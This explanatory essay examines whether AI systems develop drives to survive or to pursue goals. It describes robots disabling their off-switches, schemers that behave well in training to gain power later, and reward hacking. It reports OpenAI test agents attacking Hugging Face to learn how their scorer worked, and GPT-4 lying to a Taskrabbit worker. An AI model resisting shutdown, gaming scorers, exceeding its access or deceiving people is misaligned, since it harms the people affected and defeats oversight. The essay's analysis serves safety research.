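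Boudry is therefore right that having a goal does not by itself give a machine a reason to resist shutdown. But the payoffs are harder to get right than the example suggests. A payoff for shutdown slightly above 1 would give the robot a reason to get itself switched off, and one slightly below 1 would give it a reason to prevent shutdown if disabling the switch didn't reduce its payoff. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, including that the agent has consistent preferences and doesn't mind tampering with its shutdown button as such, the agent tries to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen if it stayed on, and tries to cause shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen afterward.

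Researchers use the term "utility indifference" for the attempt to make shutdown and continued operation equally good for a machine. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that it matters when the machine's compensation for shutdown is calculated. If the compensation depends on what the machine expects once someone can already press the shutdown button, the machine may still have a reason to avoid situations where someone can press it. *Human Control* (2023) points out that an indifferent machine also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown instruction, so it might build a helper that does not obey one. For example, a coffee robot could let people switch it off but leave behind a second robot that keeps fetching coffee.

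A different approach is to make the robot unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models such a robot, which tries to satisfy a person's preferences. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot treats this as evidence that it is about to do something wrong. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that delivering the coffee would be worth 1 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it would do harm worth −1. Delivering it regardless is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Leaving the decision to a person who always chooses correctly is worth 0.6, because the person stops the robot in the harmful cases. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its switch working.

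That reason weakens if the person makes mistakes, and in this example it disappears once the person chooses wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time. If the robot were certain that the person wanted the coffee, any chance of a mistake would give it a reason to bypass them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, in general, when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty may not be enough.

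Making a machine indifferent to how long it runs can also make it less useful. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in a small grid world without favouring longer or shorter games. In his example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent tends to press the button because it can then reach more coins. An agent trained to be neutral chooses at random between a short game and a long one, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad thinks this is a lot of usefulness to give up without good evidence that the machine would otherwise resist shutdown.

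### Why people don't reason like the coffee robot

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks this argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, she points out that someone asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources or doing everything possible to avoid being stopped.

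Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a reason why people don't behave this way. He separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the coffee example, a second goal can likewise keep the robot from disabling the switch. If the robot counted overriding a person as a loss of 0.10, disabling the switch would be worth 0.88, and it would leave the switch alone. But the second goal has to be strong enough to outweigh what the robot would gain by disabling the switch. If the coffee were worth 10 instead of 1 and the other numbers stayed the same, disabling the switch would be worth 9.88 and leaving it alone only 9.00.

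Thorstad argues that a machine could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks it to. He compares this to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but would rather drop it when Thorstad asks. A request is also evidence that the person has seen a problem.

Mitchell's example therefore shows that intelligence does not force an agent to pursue one goal at any cost, but not that a machine will have the other goals that restrain people. In his discussion of sociopaths, Byrnes argues that intelligence does not bring sympathy with it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed in the same *Quanta* essay, rejects Hinton's argument for a different reason. He thinks a system can care about its survival only if it has to maintain itself, as a living cell does, so self-preservation would have to be its central goal rather than a subgoal.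 He may be right about what caring requires, but the coffee robot keeps itself from being switched off without caring about anything in his sense.

Some researchers have tried to show, without assuming a particular goal, that staying on is useful to a machine. Thorstad discusses a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which compares what a machine would do under different assignments of payoffs to outcomes. Suppose a machine can shut down or end up in one of three other states, and that four different payoffs are assigned to these outcomes at random. Shutdown gets the best payoff only one time in four, so most assignments favour staying on. More generally, the theorem shows that keeping more options open tends to be better under most rearrangements of the payoffs.

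Thorstad objects that these rearrangements are weak evidence of how any actual machine will behave. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can move between but never leave. By the same counting method, most payoff assignments would favour going to Dreamland. If a sensible machine would treat all those states as nearly the same, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do, in Dreamland or anywhere else. The objection is convincing within its scope, because payoffs are not distributed at random. Predicting whether a machine will resist shutdown requires knowing what its makers' methods lead it to value.

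### Training selects behaviour

The coffee robot's designers can solve their problem by setting the payoff for "switched off" to 1. A trained neural network has no list of payoffs to edit, so its developers can shape it only indirectly, through the scoring used in training. Boudry's conditions can be part of that scoring, but the network may learn only to act indifferent to shutdown in the situations that came up in training, rather than to be indifferent to it.

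LeCun made a similar point in the 2019 exchange. He said that AI systems of the time were trained in advance to optimise an objective and then carried out the task without regard to that objective. He found this reassuring, because such a system could not spontaneously depart from its original behaviour. It also means that the objective does not correct the system after training, so what the system does in an unfamiliar situation depends on what it learned.

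Some AI safety researchers argue that training a system to succeed at long tasks will make it behave as though it wants things. They say a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. It would start to make sense to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

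The defenders argue that long tasks require this kind of persistence. A large engineering project runs into problems that nobody predicted, and a system that switched to a different aim at each problem would never finish. To succeed, a system has to notice what has gone wrong, find a way around it and return to the same aim. On this view, wanting in this sense is part of the ability to do the work, so developers who train for the ability also get the wanting. The defenders also claim, with less support, that a system may end up with a different aim from the one its developers trained it for. They compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who want food and friends and who use birth control.

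The first claim is close to true by definition, since it describes what being goal-directed involves. It is a good answer to anyone who expects highly capable agents with no direction. But persistence on a task is not the same as a drive. A system could work persistently on one user's project, stop when told to, and then work just as persistently on something else for the next user. Boudry denies that complex, long-term objectives inevitably lead to a robust drive for self-preservation, and the argument about long tasks doesn't show that they do. It does raise the specific danger that a system trained to get around obstacles might treat a person who tries to stop it as another obstacle. How likely that is depends on whether its training also rewarded it for stopping.

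### Several motives, one reward

A behavioural selection model of training helps to explain the second claim. In this model, training strengthens a motive to the extent that the resulting behaviour scores well. Two motives that lead to the same behaviour throughout training get the same scores, so the reward alone cannot determine which one the system learns.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes several kinds of system that could perform equally well in training. Suppose that developers train an agent to write software and reward it whenever its programs pass a set of tests. Its motive could be any of these:

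- The agent aims at what the developers are rewarding, which is software that passes because it works. Carlsmith calls such a system a "training saint".
- It aims at something that merely went along with high scores during training, such as finishing the task quickly.
- It aims at the score itself, and writes good software because that is usually how to get one.
- It aims at power later on, and performs well for now because this helps it get there. Carlsmith calls this "scheming".

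An agent could also have a mixture of these motives. The motives can lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If a test is faulty, an agent that wants working software has a reason to report the fault, while one that wants the score has a reason to exploit it. A schemer is the hardest to identify, because it has a reason to behave well on any test meant to reveal its motives.

Carlsmith's personal estimate in 2023 was that a goal-directed system would have about a 25 per cent chance of scheming if it was somewhat above human level, understood its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. His main reason for concern is that a great many goals could lead to scheming if performing well in training is a good way to gain power. One reason he gives for comfort is that schemers have to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate, which could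 lower their scores and lead training to select against them.

Experiments with simpler systems provide direct evidence that the learned goal can differ from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Getting keys had always helped during training, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake scored well.

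In the keys example, a useful means became an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a similar case from *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Researchers had trained an agent with a learned reward function that gave some reward for situations that usually came before success. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. It could keep collecting that reward there, but finishing the level would have ended the game.

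What a system learns to value can depend on its training history as well as on the rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that gets reward both for correct answers and for formatting them correctly. If the problems are too hard for it but the format is easy, training strengthens the formatting while the answers stay wrong. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on a series of goals that shared a feature, such as a colour, could end up with different values depending on the order of the stages.

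Thorstad doubts that these results say much about advanced systems. A simple agent that has only ever seen keys and chests may confuse the two, but a language model can explain why hoarding keys would miss the point. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Under that assumption, training does not constrain the agent's behaviour in new situations at all. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal goats does not have an even chance of stealing an albino snake, because learners form general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases.

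This objection is a good reason not to treat all the candidate motives as equally likely, and to think bizarre misunderstandings are less likely in capable systems. It is weaker against the other candidates, because an agent that aims for a high score may still understand what its developers wanted. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model represents the right values, but not that those values would guide it when a high score depended on ignoring them.

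### What seemed to motivate OpenAI's agents

Developers now train leading models with reinforcement learning to complete long tasks, so it matters in practice whether a model's goal is the result or the score. In reward hacking, a model gets a reward by a method its trainers never intended. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the cases it has found, but that some still slip through as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

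In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' records. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents seemed to attack primarily to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were trying to get the scorer to pass them anyway.

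Understanding the scorer was an instrumental goal, and OpenAI says the behaviour was unintended. The agents did not need a survival instinct or any hostility towards Hugging Face to develop this goal. This is strong evidence against premise 3 if "put in" means chosen on purpose. It also fits the argument about long tasks. OpenAI described one of the models involved, an internal one, as highly persistent, and Forlini reports that the agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a great deal of time and computation.

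The agents' motive is less clear. They may have been aiming for a high score for its own sake, or training may have made them so persistent that they kept trying to complete a task after honest methods had failed. Neither explanation fits everything they did. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents put their own tasks at risk by taking part in experiments to get information for the others, which would be odd if they were interested only in their own scores.

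The evidence also has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse them, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell how far the wording encouraged them to succeed by any means. The incident also took place within one set of evaluations, where every agent was scored. To find out whether such agents have a lasting drive for high scores, researchers would have to observe them on tasks that the agents had good reason to believe were not scored.

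## Whether a system without goals of its own would be safe

Premise 4 is that a system without motives would be safe. To test it, suppose the other three premises are true and someone has built a system that predicts events and answers questions but prefers no outcome to any other. Several of the dangers described so far would disappear. The coffee robot disables its switch because it values coffee, so a system that values nothing would have no reason to do the same. It would also have no reason to behave well in tests so that it can gain power later.

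Other dangers do not depend on the system's goals. It can make mistakes, as a forecaster with no stake in the weather can still miss a storm. People can also misuse the information it provides, the way a burglar might use a locksmith's manual. A system that does not seek to harm anyone can therefore still cause harm.

### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), using Google Maps as his example. The program calculates a good route and displays it, but does nothing to make the driver follow it. In Karnofsky's account, an agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out, while a tool does the same calculation and reports the result to a person, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives.

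This protects people only as far as they understand the answer. A driver can see that a route goes through a lake, but a manager who asks for the cheapest way to run a chemical plant might get a plan with thousands of steps and not notice that one of them removes a safety check. The tool can produce such a plan without any wish to harm anyone, just by searching for the lowest cost when nobody has included accidents in the cost.

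In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services". He expected AI to develop as many services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some would develop new services. In his view, the services together could do whatever a single general agent could do, so people would not need to build one. The services can still pursue goals while they work on a task, so they are "without motives" only in the sense that they have no goals beyond their assignments.

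### The parts of Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the 2019 exchange with LeCun and Russell, is trying to build a system with no goals. *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) describes his launch of LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to create a "Scientist AI". LawZero's design principle is a version of premise 1, that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds.

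Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the system into two parts. The first, a world model, generates theories that could explain the data and weights each one by how well it fits the data and how short it is. Every extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its initial probability, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable.

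An inference machine then uses the weighted theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose a patient has a rash, and the world model gives a weight of 0.7 to an allergy and 0.3 to an infection. If a drug clears up 90 per cent of such allergies and 20 per cent of such infections, the probability that it will work is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A real question would involve too many theories to calculate in full, so a neural network would learn to approximate the result.

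The system would also learn to explain human writing, whereas a base model learns to imitate it. Developers would convert most text into records that someone made a claim. If a character in a story pleads not to be switched off, the training data would record that an author wrote this plea, and the system would try to explain why. People might make a claim because it is true or because they have another reason to make it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) intend this conversion to stop the system from adopting the goals that people express. They specify what the conversion has to achieve but do not provide a finished method.

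### Why its designers expect it to have no goals

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and learns only to give accurate probabilities, has no such preference. It would have a preference if its developers counted mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

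*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent, but it is meant to have no goals and to do nothing except give probabilities. Each question should have a single correct answer, given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not pursue a plan across them. A theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer, and therefore less probable, without explaining the data any better.

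The 2026 safety case relies most on how the system learns. Developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. They also could not choose between versions by comparing their effects after release. The system could learn that a certain forecast would cause a panic, but training would not favour versions that caused or prevented panics. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested".

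This removes the pressure that strengthened unintended motives in the earlier examples, but training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The authors therefore try to show that such accidents are rare. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with a safety filter, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a limit that people have set. Their theorem states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

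R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The theorem is simple algebra, but it is hard to show that C and R are small. The paper argues that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In its example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would require it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each. If each mistake had a probability of 1 in 100 and all 10,000 were independent, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

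According to the paper, the theorem does not assume independence, and this number is only an illustration. But the assumption matters a great deal. If a single misconception, such as the belief that flattery is always harmless, caused all the mistakes, the probability of the whole set could be close to the probability of that one misconception. The paper also acknowledges that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice, although finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error would show that a proposed value of R was too low.

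Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of this line of research. The argument gives a reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in systems that developers train for approval or success, but LawZero has not yet built the system the argument describes. In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt existing language models. These have already learned to imitate people, so the full argument would not apply to the adapted models.

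### People with harmful goals

People can still use a predictor with no goals to pursue their own. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues listed designing biological weapons, optimising explosives and writing propaganda for particular groups of voters as possible misuses. Honesty would not prevent such misuse, because an accurate answer about how to make a weapon is more dangerous than an inaccurate one. A system with no preferences about outcomes would also have no reason to refuse these requests.

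They respond by adding a safety filter, which they call a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, another instance of the predictor estimates how much the answer would increase the risk of harm. The 2026 version measures this increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the system withholds an answer and 1 in 100 if it releases the answer. The log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the answer.

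The guardrail gives the complete system a preference that the predictor lacks, for answers that are less likely to cause harm. Its designers must decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues regard this as safer than a hidden preference because people can inspect it. But even an honest guardrail can miss a danger that the data do not reveal, and someone with full control of the system could remove it. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety case, and in 2025 they wrote that technical measures would have to be combined with laws and international agreements.

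### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent, as similar programs do with chatbots. The program repeatedly prompts the predictor for the next step toward some goal and carries out the answer. The predictor needs no memory, because each prompt includes the earlier results.

The program can do this even if the predictor gives only probabilities. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the goal, then takes the most likely one. In the coffee example, an accurate predictor would give a 90 per cent chance of delivering the coffee if the switch stays as it is and a 100 per cent chance if the robot disables it, so the program would disable the switch. The predictor has no goal of delivering coffee, but the program's rule for choosing actions makes the combined system goal-directed, and disabling the switch becomes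 an instrumental goal again.

Bengio and colleagues described this problem themselves in 2025 and noted that someone could create such a loop by accident. They propose checking the questions and answers with the guardrail, which they say must be at least as capable as the system it checks. In the coffee example, the guardrail could block the action if its definition of harm included interfering with the switch.

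A long series of actions is harder to check than a single one. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of harm by 1 or more, and an agent takes ten actions that each raise them by 0.5. If the increases add up, the total is 5, which turns a risk of 1 in 1,000 into one of about 13 per cent, even though the guardrail allowed every action. The 2026 safety case covers this problem and suggests a risk budget for the whole series. It leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to later work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes that work as a current research direction.

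The loop is a serious problem for premise 4, because anyone who can repeatedly question a capable predictor and act on its answers can add the missing goal. Keeping the system free of goals therefore requires controlling how people use it as well as how developers train it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A published prediction can affect the event it is about. For example, a bank might have a 5 per cent chance of failing if people expect it to survive, but a 95 per cent chance if a forecast of failure makes them withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give, even though the choice could affect whether the bank survives.

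An example from the 2026 safety case shows how a system could use this freedom to steer events. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published probability of a rise becomes the true probability, as long as it is between 25 and 75 per cent. A predictor could forecast a 75 per cent chance of a rise whenever the number was below 50 and a 25 per cent chance whenever it was above. The number would then tend to move towards 50, but someone who checked only the accuracy of the forecasts would find nothing wrong, because every forecast would be correct.

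In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. For the bank, this gives 5 per cent. This method prevents the system from choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts, but people usually want to know what will happen in the actual world, where the forecast is seen. A forecast of heavy traffic, for example, may be correct if nobody sees it but wrong if it persuades drivers to stay at home. Bengio and colleagues also suggested using a second instance of the system to check whether publishing the answer could do harm.

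The 2026 version includes publication in the question. It looks for a probability *q* that is still correct once *q* has been published:

*q* = the probability of the event, given that people see the forecast *q*.

If several values qualify, as they do for the bank, a separate program chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. If none qualifies, the program can choose the value with the smallest error. Suppose a traffic jam has an 80 per cent chance when the forecast is below 50 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. The best forecast is 50 per cent, which is 30 points too high.

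This reply makes the choice visible, but someone still has to make it. Bengio and colleagues also show that their ideal predictor could not steer the number towards 50 in a world where 50 and −50 are equivalent before the forecasts begin, because any pull towards 50 would have to come with an equal pull towards −50. This does not rule out steering towards zero, which is the same distance from both. The requirement applies to the training process, and an imperfectly trained predictor might not satisfy it.

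### Competition from agents

Even if a tool can be safe, companies may prefer to build agents. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. A tool has to wait for a person to read its answer and act on it, which makes it slower and more expensive to use. An agent can also learn which data to examine, calculations to run and experiments to try, so it may become better than a tool even at answering questions.

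Bengio and colleagues argue that choosing experiments does not require an agent. A predictor can estimate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and people can then decide which ones to run. If two theories are equally likely, for example, an experiment could show which is right if they predict opposite results, but not if they predict the same one. In the 2026 version, separate software could also search databases or run programs for the predictor, under rules that people can inspect.

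A component that looks for the most informative experiment has a narrow goal, similar to the curiosity that Byrnes thinks an intelligent machine needs. The 2025 paper warns that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and proposes preventing the system from considering experiments that involve such tampering. The design therefore still includes some goals, but it is meant to keep them narrow and put them where people can see them.

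The reply also doesn't remove the disadvantage of waiting for people. Where decisions have to be made in seconds, a company that requires human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope that a safe way to get many of the benefits of AI would make it easier to agree on limits.

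LawZero also proposes using Scientist AI to monitor other developers' agents and block their harmful actions. This would make the predictor useful in a market full of agents, but it would have to keep up with them. Critics doubt it can, because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Under the competition argument, a tool could be proven safe and still do little for public safety if most companies use something else.

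### Harm without a motive

Two critics of the idea that language models want things also warn that models could do harm without wanting anything. In the Human Progress essay, Boudry thinks chatbots' deceptive role-play is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to people's e-mail and bank accounts. He also worries that they are unpredictable and often incoherent. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

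Their warnings are consistent with their scepticism, because the software that carries out an agent's commands does not check why the agent produced them. If a model plays a desperate trader and writes a command to transfer someone's savings, the bank may transfer the money. The model could also cause the same loss without playing a character, by misreading an invoice.

A test of GPT-4 shows how role play can affect a real person. Researchers gave the model a false name and a credit card and told it to hire someone on Taskrabbit, a website for finding people to do small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said that it had a vision impairment and needed help with a visual puzzle. Quanta Magazine objects to retellings that present this as the model's own plan, since the researchers had set the task and helped the model carry it out. That is a good reason not to treat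 the episode as evidence of a motive, but the model still gave the worker a false answer.

If a system has no goals and nobody adds one through a loop, Premise 4 can therefore support the claim that it will not seek to harm anyone, but not the claim that it will not cause harm. Removing an unwanted motive would help only with an agent that had one, whereas spending limits and human approval of large payments can also prevent losses from role play, mistakes and misuse.

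## Having the concept of a drive and having the drive

An obvious objection to the second claim, that a system trained on human writing may acquire motives by learning about them, is that knowing what thirst is doesn't make anyone thirsty. Philosophers have long asked what separates understanding a motive from having it. They were mostly thinking about people, but their answers help to show what a language model would need, besides the concept of a motive, to have the motive itself.

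### Two directions of fit

Suppose a nurse believes there is water by a thirsty patient's bed, and the patient wants there to be. If there is none, the nurse's belief is false and she should give it up. The patient's desire is not false, and it disposes him to ring the bell. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, a belief functions to represent how things are, while a desire functions to make the world fit the mind.

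The distinction is usually traced to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), which describes a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Their lists might be identical. But if the shopper has butter on his list and buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

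Michael Smith restated the difference in 1987 in terms of what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief tends to disappear when a person sees that it is false, while a desire tends to persist when the person sees that the world does not match it, and disposes them to change the world. By this standard, a system that has read a million descriptions of thirst has gained at most something like the nurse's belief.

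Smith's approach leads to the dispositional account of desire, on which wanting something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of a woman who stutters to explain why the definition mentions belief. She is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't want to and doesn't look for ways to do it. The definition still has counterexamples. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may serve that way because of the belief, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. Some philosophers therefore add that a desire must have the function of producing the action, a function the player's belief doesn't have.

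Some philosophers reject the idea that desire is a push towards action. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* argues that desires represent how good or bad the options are, and can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can. Only the intention that results from weighing the options and an automatic urge to move, which is one part of a desire, have world-to-mind fit. On this view, a desire is closer to information than Smith allows, but turning that information into action still takes a decision process.

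### Whether a judgement can motivate by itself

According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume, belief alone never motivates anyone. *Moral Motivation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) describes this as probably still the dominant view and gives the example of a sick woman who believes that an antibiotic will cure her infection. Her belief leads her to take the drug only if she also wants to be cured or judges that she ought to treat the infection. One argument for the theory is that if beliefs were enough, people with the same beliefs should be motivated in the same way.

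Opponents of the theory disagree with it about the exception in the antibiotic example, the judgment that one ought to do something. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon, among others, argue that some moral beliefs motivate without any prior desire. Some think believing it right to keep a promise moves a person directly, while others think the belief produces a desire, which then moves her. A third group limits the claim to people whose moral belief is part of a full understanding of how to live.

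David Lewis used decision theory to argue against a related view, that wanting something is just believing it to be good. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she will go to a school meeting and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that going would be good. A friend then tells her that at least one of these is true. This rules out one of four equally likely cases, the one in which she stays at home and going would not be good. Going would be good in two of the remaining three, so her belief that it would be good rises to 2/3. If the desire were the belief, its strength would also be 2/3. But decision theory measures how much she wants to go by supposing that she does go. She goes in two of the remaining cases, and going is good in one of them, so the strength of her desire is 1/2. Defenders of the view have replied with different versions of it, and others doubt that decision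 theory describes desire and goodness correctly.

Brain research has not settled whether a desire must come before a moral belief or can result from it. In *Moral judgment and motivation*, May (2012) points out that opponents of the Humean theory can often accept that normal action always requires a desire.

If the Humean theory applies to every kind of mind, a language model could learn everything that people believe about motives and still need something else to motivate it. If the theory's opponents are right, some learning could motivate by itself, but only learning of a particular kind. Their examples are judgements about what one ought to do oneself. A reader who learns that sailors fear drowning gains a belief about sailors, so even the anti-Humean view gives little reason to expect the reader to start fearing drowning.

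### People who understand without wanting

Damage to the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain, can cause auto-activation deficit. In the 1980s, the neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients who could spend hours doing nothing. The patients said their minds were empty, although they did not seem unhappy about it. Their intelligence was largely intact, and they could do calculations when asked. In 2008, Liane Schmidt and colleagues asked patients with this condition to squeeze a handle. The patients could squeeze as hard as they were told to about as well as other people could, but the chance of winning more money made little difference to how hard they squeezed.

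These patients show that someone can understand rewards and be able to work for them without the prospect of a reward leading them to act. It is less clear what the patients have lost. On the dispositional account, their desires have gone or become very weak. But the philosopher Galen Strawson argued that people whose injuries removed their dispositions to act would still have desires if they could feel pleased or displeased at how things turned out. The patients also act when someone prompts them, so they may have kept their dispositions but lost the ability to trigger them without prompting.

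People with pain asymbolia, which usually follows damage to a brain region called the insula, can recognise a pinprick as painful without pulling away, and some of them smile or laugh. Nikola Grahek took the condition to show that the sensation of pain can occur without its unpleasantness. Colin Klein argues instead that these patients have stopped caring about their bodies, since they may also ignore threats that cause no pain. Few cases are available to decide between these interpretations, but in both, a person can classify a state correctly and lack the motive that normally goes with it.

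Philosophers have argued most about an imaginary person, the amoralist, who seems rational and strong-willed, judges that some acts are wrong, and doesn't care. He is a counterexample to motivational internalism, which Bromwich (2013) defines as the thesis that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Internalists can reply that the amoralist makes no moral judgement of his own and only reports what other people call wrong. They could say the same of the sociopaths in Byrnes's argument, who can say what is honourable without wanting to be. If the internalists are right, correct answers to moral questions do not prove that a person or a chatbot has made a moral judgement.

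A novelist who invents a murderer uses her understanding of a motive more fully than any of these people. She has to work out whom he resents, when he will strike and how he will hide the knife. She can do all this without wanting to kill anyone, which shows that a writer can use the concept of a motive to produce detailed behaviour on the page without changing her own conduct. The separation may not always be complete, since some writers and actors report that a character's moods stay with them after work.

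The comparison between a novelist and a language model also has a weak point. The novelist has motives of her own, such as finishing the book, which explain why she writes about a murder but does not commit one. A base model may have no equivalent. And when the model runs as an agent, writing about an action can also carry it out.

### Understanding motives by simulating them

These cases suggest that having the concept of a motive is separate from having the motive. The best reason to think the two can still be closely connected is simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s to explain how people understand each other.

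Goldman used an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two men share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Almost everyone says the second man will be more upset. Few people have learned a general rule about missed flights. According to Goldman, people answer by imagining being each man and seeing how they react.

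In a simulation, a person sets aside her own beliefs and desires as far as she can and uses pretend ones instead. Her ordinary decision-making then works on the pretend inputs and produces a decision, such as shouting at the airline clerk. Because the process runs "offline", she doesn't shout, and instead uses the decision to predict what the man will do.

The rival view, known as theory-theory, is that people apply general knowledge about how minds work. There is evidence on both sides. Andrew Calder and colleagues reported in 2000 on a man with damage to the insula and nearby regions who had difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in others, as simulation theory predicts. But Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found in 2006 that people born unable to feel pain could recognise it in other people's faces about as well as anyone else. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols have argued against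 simulation theory using predictions that people get wrong. For example, shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings tend to take the pair on the far right, which surprises most people who hear about it. If people predicted the choice with the same decision-making that produces it, they should get it right. Simulation theorists answer that imagining a row of stockings does not provide the same input as standing in front of one.

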